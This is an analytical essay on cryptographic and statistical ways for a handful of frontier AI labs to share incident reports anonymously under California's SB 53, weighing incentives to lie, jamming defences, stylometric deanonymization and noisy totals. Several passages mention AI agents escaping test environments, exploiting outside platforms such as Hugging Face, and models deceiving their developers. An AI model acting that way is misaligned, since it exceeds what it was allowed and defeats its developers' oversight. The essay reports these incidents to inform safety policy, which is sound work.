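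| Did most labs have one? | No; truly no | No; truly yes | Yes; truly yes |

Parity is reversible. The announced answer is wrong in every case, so lab 1 only has to turn it around.

An anonymous veto answers the question "Did anyone have an incident?" This question is dominated, meaning that a single lab's input can determine the answer. A lab that had an incident knows the answer is yes whatever the center announces, so it can falsely report no and still know the truth. If no other lab had an incident, its rivals then wrongly hear no. A lab without an incident can't gain this way, because if it falsely reported yes, it would always hear yes and learn nothing about the other labs. The labs with a reason to lie are therefore those that had incidents, which are the ones a regulator most needs to hear from.

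Asking "did most labs have an incident?" gives a lab that wants to know the answer a reason to report truthfully. If it hid an incident and the protocol returned no, it couldn't tell whether the true answer was no or yes. But the question is of little use as an early warning, because most labs would already have had an incident by the time the answer was yes.

A secure sum has the same weakness as parity. A lab that had three incidents but enters seven can subtract four from the total to get the correct figure, while its rivals believe the inflated one. For ranked values such as test scores, Shoham and Tennenholtz report that computing the highest or lowest value also has this weakness, but computing any rank in between does not. Labs that wanted to know how close the race was, as the Responsible Pioneer Protocol intends, would therefore do better to ask for the second-best score than the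 best.

If the parties' bits are independent, a small payment for giving the decisive answer makes truthful reporting worthwhile for any dominated function, but not for a reversible one. The center would pay each lab a small amount for saying yes. A lab without an incident wouldn't lie for the money as long as it valued learning the true answer more. The payments would also have to be anonymous, or they would reveal which labs had said yes.

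If the labs' bits are correlated, as they might be when several labs use the same flawed tool, payments can give the labs a reason to follow the protocol for any function. In that case, a center that occasionally announces a wrong answer on purpose can do the same for parity without paying anyone, but not for "did anyone have an incident?".

The theorem relies on an assumption about what the labs want, which could be wrong in either direction. A lab that expects a lawsuit may care more about hiding its own incident than about learning anything, and might then answer no to every question. Another lab may want its rivals to know about a danger, because an accident at any of them could bring new rules for all. If no lab wants to mislead the others, even the parity function is safe. McGrew, Porter and Shoham extended the analysis to parties that also want to hide their own input or learn the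 others'. They considered all 24 rankings of the four wishes, which reduce to four distinct cases.

### False inputs and false claims

Proofs of security against malicious participants don't solve this problem, because they don't count a false input as cheating. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, explain the usual definition, which compares a protocol with an imaginary version in which everyone hands their inputs to a trusted party that computes the result. The protocol is secure if participants can't achieve anything in it that they couldn't achieve in the imaginary version. A lab could give the trusted party a false incident count, so it can also enter one in a secure protocol. The proof guarantees that a lab can't read its rivals' counts or make its own count depend on theirs, but not that the count it enters is true.

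Shoham and Tennenholtz assume a trusted center, so better cryptography can't overcome their negative results. A lab could prove in zero knowledge that its count matches a log it had already committed to. This would force a dishonest lab to lie when it wrote the log, before it knew which lie would be useful, but the log could still be false.

Economists ran into the same difficulty when they modeled information sharing between firms. Their early models let firms choose whether to reveal information but assumed that anything they revealed was true. In 1993, Amir Ziv dropped that assumption. According to *Communication in Cournot Oligopoly*, the two firms in Ziv's model sell the same product, and each knows its own cost per unit but not the other's. Ziv proved that if the firms can mislead each other, they always will.

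Suppose, for example, that the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units sold, and each firm's cost is $40 a unit. If both firms know this, each makes 20 units, the price is $60 and each earns $400. Now suppose firm 1 claims that its cost is only $10 and firm 2 believes it. Firm 2 expects firm 1 to make 40 units, so it cuts its own output to 10. With its true cost of $40, firm 1 does best by making 25. The price is then $65, so firm 1 earns $625 and firm 2 earns $250. Firm 1 would like to make the same claim whatever its true cost, so firm 2 has no reason to believe it.

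Ziv proposes making claims expensive, so that a firm gains from claiming a low cost only if its cost really is low. In some cases this expense exceeds the benefit of sharing cost information. Ziv also observes that the firms may be unable to punish lies by contract, because such a contract could violate antitrust law.

A lab's claim to be ahead is much like a firm's claim to have low costs. If the claim convinces rivals that they can't catch up, they may invest less. If the lab expects them to hurry instead, it has a reason to understate its lead. In both cases, rivals would be wise to ignore the claim unless the lab proves its score on an auditor's test.

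Labs are less tempted to falsify incident counts, because a false entry in an anonymous total doesn't make any particular lab look good. But all the labs benefit if legislators see a low total, so the published figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

A warning about a flaw in a shared tool is much harder to fake if it includes the steps that trigger the flaw, because rival labs can try them the same day. This is a good reason to prefer detailed technical reports to counts, even though the detail makes the sender easier to recognize.

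### Traps and proofs against jamming

A lab that jams the protocol destroys other labs' reports, while one that lies about itself corrupts only its own contribution. Cryptographers have made much more progress against jamming than against lying.

Chaum's defense relies on traps. The labs commit to their announcements in advance, and every lab reserves exactly one slot in each round, whether or not it has anything to report. It works like this:

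1. A lab with nothing to report picks a random message. It publishes an encrypted note stating which position it will reserve and what it will send.
2. It reserves that position and sends the random message in the resulting slot.
3. If the message arrives garbled, the lab publishes the key to its note, which proves that the slot was a trap.
4. All the labs reveal their pairwise keys for that slot. This exposes no report, because the slot didn't contain one.

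Suppose lab 2 had set a trap in the three-lab round and lab 3 announced 0. Lab 3's keys were k13 = 0 and k23 = 1, so it should have announced 1. To explain the 0, it has to lie about one of the keys, and the lab that shares that key will contradict it. If each pair signed its keys beforehand, the signatures show who is lying. Without signatures, the two labs at least stop sharing keys with each other, so a lab that keeps jamming eventually has no one left to share keys with.

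When incidents are rare, random audits are almost useless, but traps are more effective. Suppose that five labs take part, one has a real report, and every idle lab has set a trap. Of the four slots that a jammer doesn't own, three are traps. If it garbles one of the four at random, it has a 75 percent chance of hitting a trap. To be sure of destroying the report, it has to garble all four. In a week without reports, every slot it could attack is a trap.

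The commitments are essential because without them a jammer could wait for the other firms' announcements, tell the English report from the random characters in the traps, and garble only the report.

A lab that springs a trap loses some anonymity. Each lab has only one slot, so proving that a slot was its trap also proves that the lab did not write that week's report.

Waidner and Pfitzmann found a more serious problem, which they call a kamikaze attack. A dishonest lab publishes a note claiming position 310 as its trap but reserves a different position. If an honest lab reserves 310, the attacker garbles that slot, opens its note and demands an investigation. Everyone then reveals their keys, which exposes the honest lab as the author of its report and makes it look like the jammer. The attacker loses one of its shared keys each time, hence the name. If nobody reserves 310, the attempt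 goes unnoticed and the attacker can try again in the next round.

A larger reservation block makes the attacker much less likely to hit another lab's slot. With five labs and 25 positions, the attacker would hit one in about 15 percent of rounds. With 1,024 positions, that falls to about 0.4 percent, or roughly once in five years of weekly rounds, and most of the slots hit would contain traps rather than reports.

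In Waidner and Pfitzmann's repair, each lab sends its encrypted note through the slot it has reserved, so only a slot's owner can declare it a trap. The report or trap follows in a second, matching slot. Between the two slots, the labs hold an open discussion, and any lab that noticed interference can stop the round and have the reservations and notes investigated. Investigating these is safe because every lab reserves a slot and sends a note whether or not it has a report. Someone who broke the commitment scheme could disrupt this channel but could not use the break to identify a sender, which is useful given the doubts about cryptography since December.

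Golle and Juels replace traps with a zero-knowledge proof, which each lab attaches to its announcement to show that the announcement consists of its keys and at most one message. The other labs can reject a bad announcement at once. Labs don't need to reserve slots first, although two messages may still collide. If a lab drops out, the rest can rebuild its missing part in one more round, provided most of them are honest.

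This speed weakens the anonymity in two ways. The proofs use pairing-based cryptography, which is on the NSA's list, so anyone who can break it might learn who sent old reports. Each lab also gives the others shares of its private key to make recovery possible. If any three of five labs can rebuild a missing announcement, they could also unmask one that isn't missing. In Chaum's version, four labs would have to collude to expose the fifth.

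Corrigan-Gibbs and Ford's system, Dissent, gives each member exactly one message per round, so one lab can't pose as three. Each member encrypts a description of its message in layers. The members take turns removing a layer from every description and shuffling the list, until everyone can read the descriptions but nobody can tell who wrote which. Each description tells every member what to transmit and includes a hash of that transmission. If a member transmits something else, the sender whose message was spoiled can anonymously accuse that member in another shuffle.

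In tests on a simulated long-distance network, Dissent sent a 1-megabyte message in less than a minute among 4 members, in 4 minutes among 20 and in 14 minutes among 40. The prototype left out the accusation step, so these times apply only when nobody cheats. The delay would matter little to a handful of labs filing short weekly reports.

Larger groups need a different arrangement. Wolinsky, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2012), in *Dissent in Numbers*, had members send their messages through a few independent servers, at least one of which must be honest. Finding a jammer was still slow. Corrigan-Gibbs, Wolinsky and Ford (2012), in *Proactively Accountable Anonymous Messaging in Verdict*, combined this arrangement with Golle and Juels's idea. In Verdict, each member proves that it either owns the current slot or is adding nothing to it. A round takes about a second in a group of 100. Members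 can also use ordinary, faster announcements and switch to proofs only after someone jams a round. In a group of 1,000, this cut the time to identify a jammer from 20 minutes to 26 seconds.

Verdict's fastest version processes about 20 kilobytes a second, compared with 600 for ordinary announcements. At 20 kilobytes a second, a 2,000-byte report takes a tenth of a second. This version doesn't need pairings, but the tests used P-256, one of the 256-bit elliptic curves now in doubt.

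| Defense | What anonymity depends on | Whom the labs must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chaum's traps | Pairwise keys, and nobody claiming a false trap | A register that shows everyone the same announcements |
| Waidner and Pfitzmann | Pairwise keys | The same kind of register |
| Golle and Juels | Pairing-based cryptography | A majority of the labs |
| Dissent | Public-key encryption | At least one other member |
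| Verdict | Discrete logarithms | At least one server |

Waidner and Pfitzmann's version seems the best choice for five labs reporting weekly. It is slower than the others, but the labs have a week to run it, and its anonymity doesn't depend on any calculation remaining hard.

### When cheating pays

A lab can pass all of these checks while putting a false warning in its own slot or staying silent. If anything deters labs from doing either, it will be the fear of being found out another way.

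Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary may cheat, but weighs the risk of being caught. They had in mind companies and institutions that can't be relied on to behave honestly but could not tolerate the embarrassment of exposure. Under their definition, a protocol's designer can choose the minimum chance of catching a cheat, called the deterrence factor, and lower it to reduce computation.

Their two-party protocol shows the tradeoff. One party prepares several encrypted copies of the calculation, and the other opens all but one to check them. With ℓ copies, and each input bit split into m random pieces, the deterrence factor is (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)). This is 50 percent when both numbers are 3, about 90 percent when both are 10, and 95 percent with 21 copies and 11 pieces.

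If 1 percent of a lab's records are false, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of catching it. Whether that is enough to deter the lab depends on the penalty. Under California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), part of SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, for example for failing to report an incident. The expected fine for one violation is therefore at most 0.95 × $1 million = $950,000. If the lab keeps its gains even when caught, and leaving aside reputation and other liability, cheating pays once the gain exceeds that amount. A company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold would take in $950,000 in less than 17 hours.

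The threshold is much higher if a lab loses its gain when the state catches it. The lab then keeps the gain only 5 percent of the time, so cheating pays only if 0.05 times the gain exceeds $950,000, or if the gain exceeds $19 million. Aumann and Lindell draw the same distinction between two versions of their definition. A cheat who is caught still learns the other parties' secrets under the weaker version, but learns nothing under the stronger one. Aumann and Lindell compare this to whether a bank robber who is caught may keep the money. A regulator could take away a lab's gain by delaying the product launch that the lab had hidden an incident to protect.

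| Chance of detection | Largest fine | Cheating pays above, if the lab keeps its gain | Cheating pays above, if it loses its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $1 million | $950,000 | $19 million |
| 95% | $10 million | $9.5 million | $190 million |
| 0.03% | $1 million | $300 | $300 |

The $10 million in the second row was the maximum in an earlier version of SB 53. An amendment reduced it to $1 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

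Reputation may matter more than any of these fines, especially to a company that markets itself as careful. The fines might not apply to the anonymous channel. SB 53 penalizes a developer for hiding a reportable incident from the state, but has no rule against jamming a voluntary round or sending rivals a false warning. The labs would have to agree on their own penalty, such as expulsion, and would need evidence to impose it. Cryptographers have since extended Aumann and Lindell's approach to give honest parties a certificate of the cheating that they can show to a judge.

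In the last row of the table, a lab that has falsified one record in a log of a million faces 300 random checks and an expected fine of $300.

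## Whether anonymity survives among a handful of developers

Suppose five labs all follow the protocol and one of them sends a true report of an accident. Chaum proved that the transmission gives readers no new reason to suspect any particular lab. His proof doesn't cover the wording of the report or anything readers know from other sources. A few revealing words might do little harm among thousands of possible senders, but they can be enough to identify one lab out of five.

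### How two details can identify a lab

At first, each lab has a 20 percent chance of being the sender. The report then mentions that the agents escaped through a particular brand of test software, which lab 2 is known to favor. Suppose that a report from lab 2 would mention this with a probability of 0.9, and a report from any of the other four with a probability of 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that lab 2 wrote the report is now

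(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 69 percent.

The odds that the report came from lab 2 start at 1 to 4. The detail is nine times as likely in a report from lab 2 as in one from any other lab, so it multiplies the odds by 9, to 9 to 4. A second detail of the same strength, such as an unusual way of scoring tests, raises them to 81 to 4, a probability of 95 percent, and a third would raise the probability to 99.5 percent. A rival lab can be slightly more certain than an outsider because it can rule itself out. It starts at odds of 1 to 3 and reaches 75 percent after one detail and 96 percent after two.

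These probabilities are invented. Details reveal less together when they are related. If every lab that uses the software also scores its tests that way, the second detail adds no information. A detail also becomes less revealing as incidents become more common. In November, the Governor of California referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which AI models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If each of the other labs had a 50 percent chance of mentioning the same software, the detail would raise lab 2's probability only to 31 percent.

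A careful sender can leave out details that would help identify its lab, such as a description of its own test environment, which gives away a lot. If all five labs use the same tool, any of them could have reported a flaw in it, so the sender can describe that flaw fully and reveal almost nothing about itself. An anonymous warning can therefore still be useful to rivals, but a regulator judging whether the lab was careless needs the details that identify it.

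### Dates, absences and later news

If a lab reports an accident promptly in a weekly round, readers can date the accident to within a few days. They can then look for a lab that postponed a launch or suddenly changed its products around that time.

Later news can reveal exactly which developer sent an anonymous report. If OpenAI had anonymously warned its rivals in July 2026 about agents that left a hacking test and entered a model-sharing platform, the rivals would have known who sent the warning as soon as OpenAI revealed that the agents at Hugging Face were its own. The same could happen after any incident with an outside victim. A near miss inside one lab's own systems may never reach the press, so the lab that reports it has a better chance of staying anonymous.

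Signed follow-up messages create another risk, because readers can compare the rounds in which the messages appeared. Wolinsky, Syta and Ford (2013), in *Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks*, give the example of Alice, who blogs anonymously about corruption in her city government. An administrator at the local internet provider lists the customers who were online when each post appeared. Every other customer will eventually be offline when Alice posts, so the overlap between the lists shrinks until only she is left.

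The labs would face the same attack if they repeated failed rounds without the absent members. When a linked message appears in a round that lab 4 missed, lab 4 can't have written it. Two more such rounds, one without lab 1 and one without lab 5, would leave only labs 2 and 3. Silence also gives information. Suppose lab 2 takes part in five rounds that lab 3 misses, and the regulator's question goes unanswered in all five. If the sender stays silent in half the rounds it attends, the chance that it is lab 2 falls from 50 percent to 0.5^5 / (0.5^5 + 1), or about 3 percent.

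The strictest defense is to accept messages only when every member is present. Wolinsky and colleagues consider this unusable in most situations, but five companies with a week to complete each round could probably manage it. However, any lab could then close the channel by staying away.

### What the writing gives away

A lab may well draft its report with its own AI model, and the model's style can identify the lab. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written a text. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In a similar test on four smaller models, the classifier scored 96.3 percent. Limiting those models to one paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy only to 93 percent, and requiring plain text lowered it to 91.4 percent.

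Attribution is harder when the classifier hasn't seen the topic or the model version before. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five model families on texts of roughly 90 to 220 words, a plausible length for a short incident statement. Its method was right 99.7 percent of the time under familiar conditions and 74 percent when both the topic and the version were new. An incident report written by an unreleased model would be closer to the second case.

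Disguising the text helps less than the accuracy figures suggest. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase texts from eight models in full, then removed formatting, punctuation and capital letters. The classifier's accuracy in identifying the source model fell from 81 to 56 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. If the wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other seven models, the classifier is still about nine times as likely to name a given model when that model wrote the text as when another one did. The disguised style is therefore as strong a clue as the mention of lab 2's test software. Either clue would raise the probability that the report came from lab 2 from 20 to about 69 percent, and both together would raise it to about 95 percent.

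The evidence on human authors is more mixed. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave language models the title and abstract of a scientific paper and asked which of five experts in the field had written it. The best model chose correctly 42 percent of the time, and graduate researchers did so 11 percent of the time on a small set of papers. The models in the study are far behind today's best.

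In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues gave AI agents web access and profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and links removed. The agents correctly identified 67 percent of the users, and 90 percent of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. These users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide. In a more realistic test, the agents identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work, though the researchers couldn't fully verify the matches. An incident report that describes an experiment might contain similar clues about who wrote it.

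The journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from 125 unpublished words, according to her article in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Others have had less success. One person discussing the LessWrong forum post *Claude knows who you are* had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes reflected subject matter more than style. A commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* reported weaker results than with Opus 4.7 on a small set of samples.

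In Piper's tests, Claude could not identify friends who had published little, but it sometimes named other people from their circle. Such errors would be poor protection for an engineer's employer, because a model that names the wrong engineer at the right lab has still identified the lab. If it names a friend at another lab, an innocent company comes under suspicion.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes having an AI agent explain which features identify an author, then using that explanation to guide a rewrite. Rewriting news articles this way made their authors harder to identify while keeping the articles' meaning. It would not remove clues in the facts themselves.

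### A court order for the keys

Two labs hold a copy of each pairwise key, so a court could obtain lab 2's keys either from lab 2 or from the labs that share them. With all of lab 2's keys, the court could read what lab 2 sent. But if labs 2 and 3 had both deleted k23, the key they shared, after the earlier three-lab round, the court could use the remaining keys to rule out lab 1 but could not tell which of labs 2 and 3 had sent the message.

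Deletion therefore protects lab 2 only if at least one other lab also deletes its copy. It also has to happen early enough to be lawful, because American courts can penalize a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit. The lab that has just had an accident may be the first to expect one. A standing rule that every lab deletes its keys a day after each round would look less suspicious than a sudden deletion, but the lab with the accident might have to suspend it. The labs would also have to settle any dispute about jamming within that day, because they need the keys to investigate.

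A ring signature avoids this problem because even someone with all five private keys couldn't tell which lab had signed. But a court may not need the keys, since it can order each lab to produce its drafts and emails, or question staff under oath about who sent the report.

Wolinsky and colleagues suggest that a large group of possible senders could help an accused person raise doubt in court, though they acknowledge that this defense is weak in general. Here there are only five possible senders, and one detail can make it 69 percent likely that lab 2 was the sender. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. A judge would probably want more evidence than this calculation, but might consider it a good reason to order a search of lab 2's files.

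### Subtracting from California's total

According to the statute text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, California's yearly report will cover the critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since the previous report. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. As CalMatters points out, the public won't learn which models were involved. The law doesn't specify how the office should anonymize the figures.

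Suppose the report gives a total of five incidents across five labs. If Lab 1 had three, it knows that its four rivals had two between them. If it had all five, it knows that they had none. The statute doesn't prevent this, because a company can subtract its own number from the total without breaking any rule.

A breakdown would reveal more. If the state sorted five incidents by the law's four kinds and by whether they involved internal use, most of the eight categories would contain one incident or none. Three of the four kinds also require death, injury or a catastrophe, and such events would be hard to keep out of the news. Readers could subtract those incidents too, leaving mainly the cases in which a model deceived its developer, which a company is most likely to have kept quiet.

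The first total may be very low, since Pho reported that even OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not count under SB 53. If the total is one, each lab without an incident knows that one of its four rivals had one.

New York and Illinois will begin publishing their own reports later, and readers can subtract one state's total from another's when the periods overlap. If one state counts five incidents from January to December and another counts four of the same incidents from January to November, the fifth happened in December. A lab that delayed a launch that month might then come under suspicion.

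### Adding noise to the total

Differential privacy is a method of publishing statistics with enough random noise to hide any one person's or event's contribution. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. The publisher chooses a number called epsilon (ε), and smaller values mean more noise and more privacy. Take two sets of reports, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra incident. For any set S of figures that the state might publish,

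P(figure from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(figure from D′ is in S).

With ε = 1, the published figure can therefore change a reader's odds that a particular incident occurred by a factor of at most 2.72. A reader who thought the chance was 50 percent could end up no higher than 73 percent. The report's detail about test software changed the odds by a factor of 9.

The usual way to hide a contribution to a total is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × Δ / ε, where Δ is the most that the hidden contribution could change the total. One incident changes the total by 1, so at ε = 1 the standard deviation is about 1.4. If the true total were 5, the published figure would fall between 2 and 8 about 95 percent of the time. Lab 1 could still subtract its own three incidents, but the result would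 be only a rough estimate of its rivals' total.

This protects a single incident but not a company with several. If lab 2 had three, removing them would lower the total by 3, and the published figure could change a reader's odds by a factor of up to e^3, or about 20. To protect the whole company at ε = 1, the state has to decide how many incidents one company might contribute and scale the noise to that number.

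| What the noise hides at ε = 1 | Standard deviation | 95 percent range for a true total of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One incident | 1.4 | 2 to 8 |
| A company with up to 3 incidents | 4.2 | −4 to 14 |
| A company with up to 5 incidents | 7.1 | −10 to 20 |

The state could replace negative figures with zero, but the total would be no more informative. The state would also have to ignore any incidents above the limit, so the total would be least accurate when one company kept failing.

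Counting the companies that had incidents, instead of the incidents themselves, removes the need for a limit, because each company changes the count by at most 1. But if two of the five companies had incidents, the 95 percent range would run from −1 to 5, which includes every possible count.

The governor's advisers have proposed broader incident reporting, which would help only partly. Adding noise of 1.4 to a total of 50 would hide any single incident and keep the total quite accurate. But hiding the contribution of a company that might account for 20 of the 50 would take noise of about 28. Differential privacy works well for a census because one household barely affects the result, whereas one of five labs can account for most of a total.

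Repeated publication weakens the protection further. If the same incident appears in reports from all three states, and each adds its own noise at ε = 1, the combined protection is only ε = 3. Legislators would also struggle to see a trend. If incidents rose from five to eight in a year, even noise that protects only single incidents would give the difference between the two published figures a standard deviation of 2, which could easily hide the rise.

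### What better protection would cost the regulator

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Each way of protecting the source's anonymity removes some of that evidence.

A fixed form with checkboxes would hide writing style best. California's form requires a short statement in the developer's own words, and limiting its length would not hide which model had written it. Checkboxes would still reveal facts, and a box that only lab 2 is likely to tick would reveal as much as a sentence. The form should therefore mainly cover things the labs have in common, such as the type of tool that failed. The regulator would then lose the order of events and anything the form's designers hadn't foreseen, and rivals would lose the steps they need to reproduce a flaw. An attachment limited to the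 shared tool could restore those steps at little risk to the sender.

If the channel released reports every three months and removed the dates, readers could no longer match a report to one week's events. But with only a few serious incidents a year, a three-month batch might contain a single report, and the press might already have identified the company. The regulator would also get the reports too late to warn anyone, and perhaps after the labs had replaced the model involved. Delay seems more suitable for yearly statistics than for warnings.

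A wider group could include smaller developers and cloud companies. This lowers each member's starting probability, but less than one might hope:

| Equally likely senders | No details | One detail | Two details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 20 | 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 37 | 3% | 20% | 69% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 45% |

The group would have to grow from 5 to 37 members to offset a single identifying detail, and that assumes every new member could plausibly have written the report. A cloud company that doesn't build frontier models can't have tested an unreleased one of its own, so a report about such a test would reduce the group to the original five.

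Gloire and Mitra's experiments show that anonymity depends heavily on who else is in the group. When the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, the model produced shortlists averaging 1.8 names, which included the true author 84 percent of the time. When the candidates worked on closely related topics, the shortlists averaged 2.8 names and included the author only about half the time. Adding five frontier developers to the group would therefore protect a sender better than adding 30 companies of other kinds, though there may not be five more to add.

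A wider group means vaguer reports for the regulator. If members leave out everything that only a frontier lab could know, the regulator can't tell whether a warning concerns the most capable models or a small company's chatbot. Each new member is also another company that can read the reports, leak them or hold up a round.

Publishing only whether the total passed a threshold would reveal less than publishing the total. Suppose the state announces whether there were five or more incidents. If the answer is yes, a lab with three knows only that its rivals had at least two. Subtraction still works near the threshold, because if the answer is no, a lab with four knows that its rivals had none. The state could add noise to the total before comparing it with the threshold. At ε = 1, the announcement would be right only about 70 percent of the time if the true total were five, but almost always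 if it were ten. The legislature would know roughly whether incidents were common, but it could not distinguish ten from 50, or tell whether they came from one careless lab or five unlucky ones.
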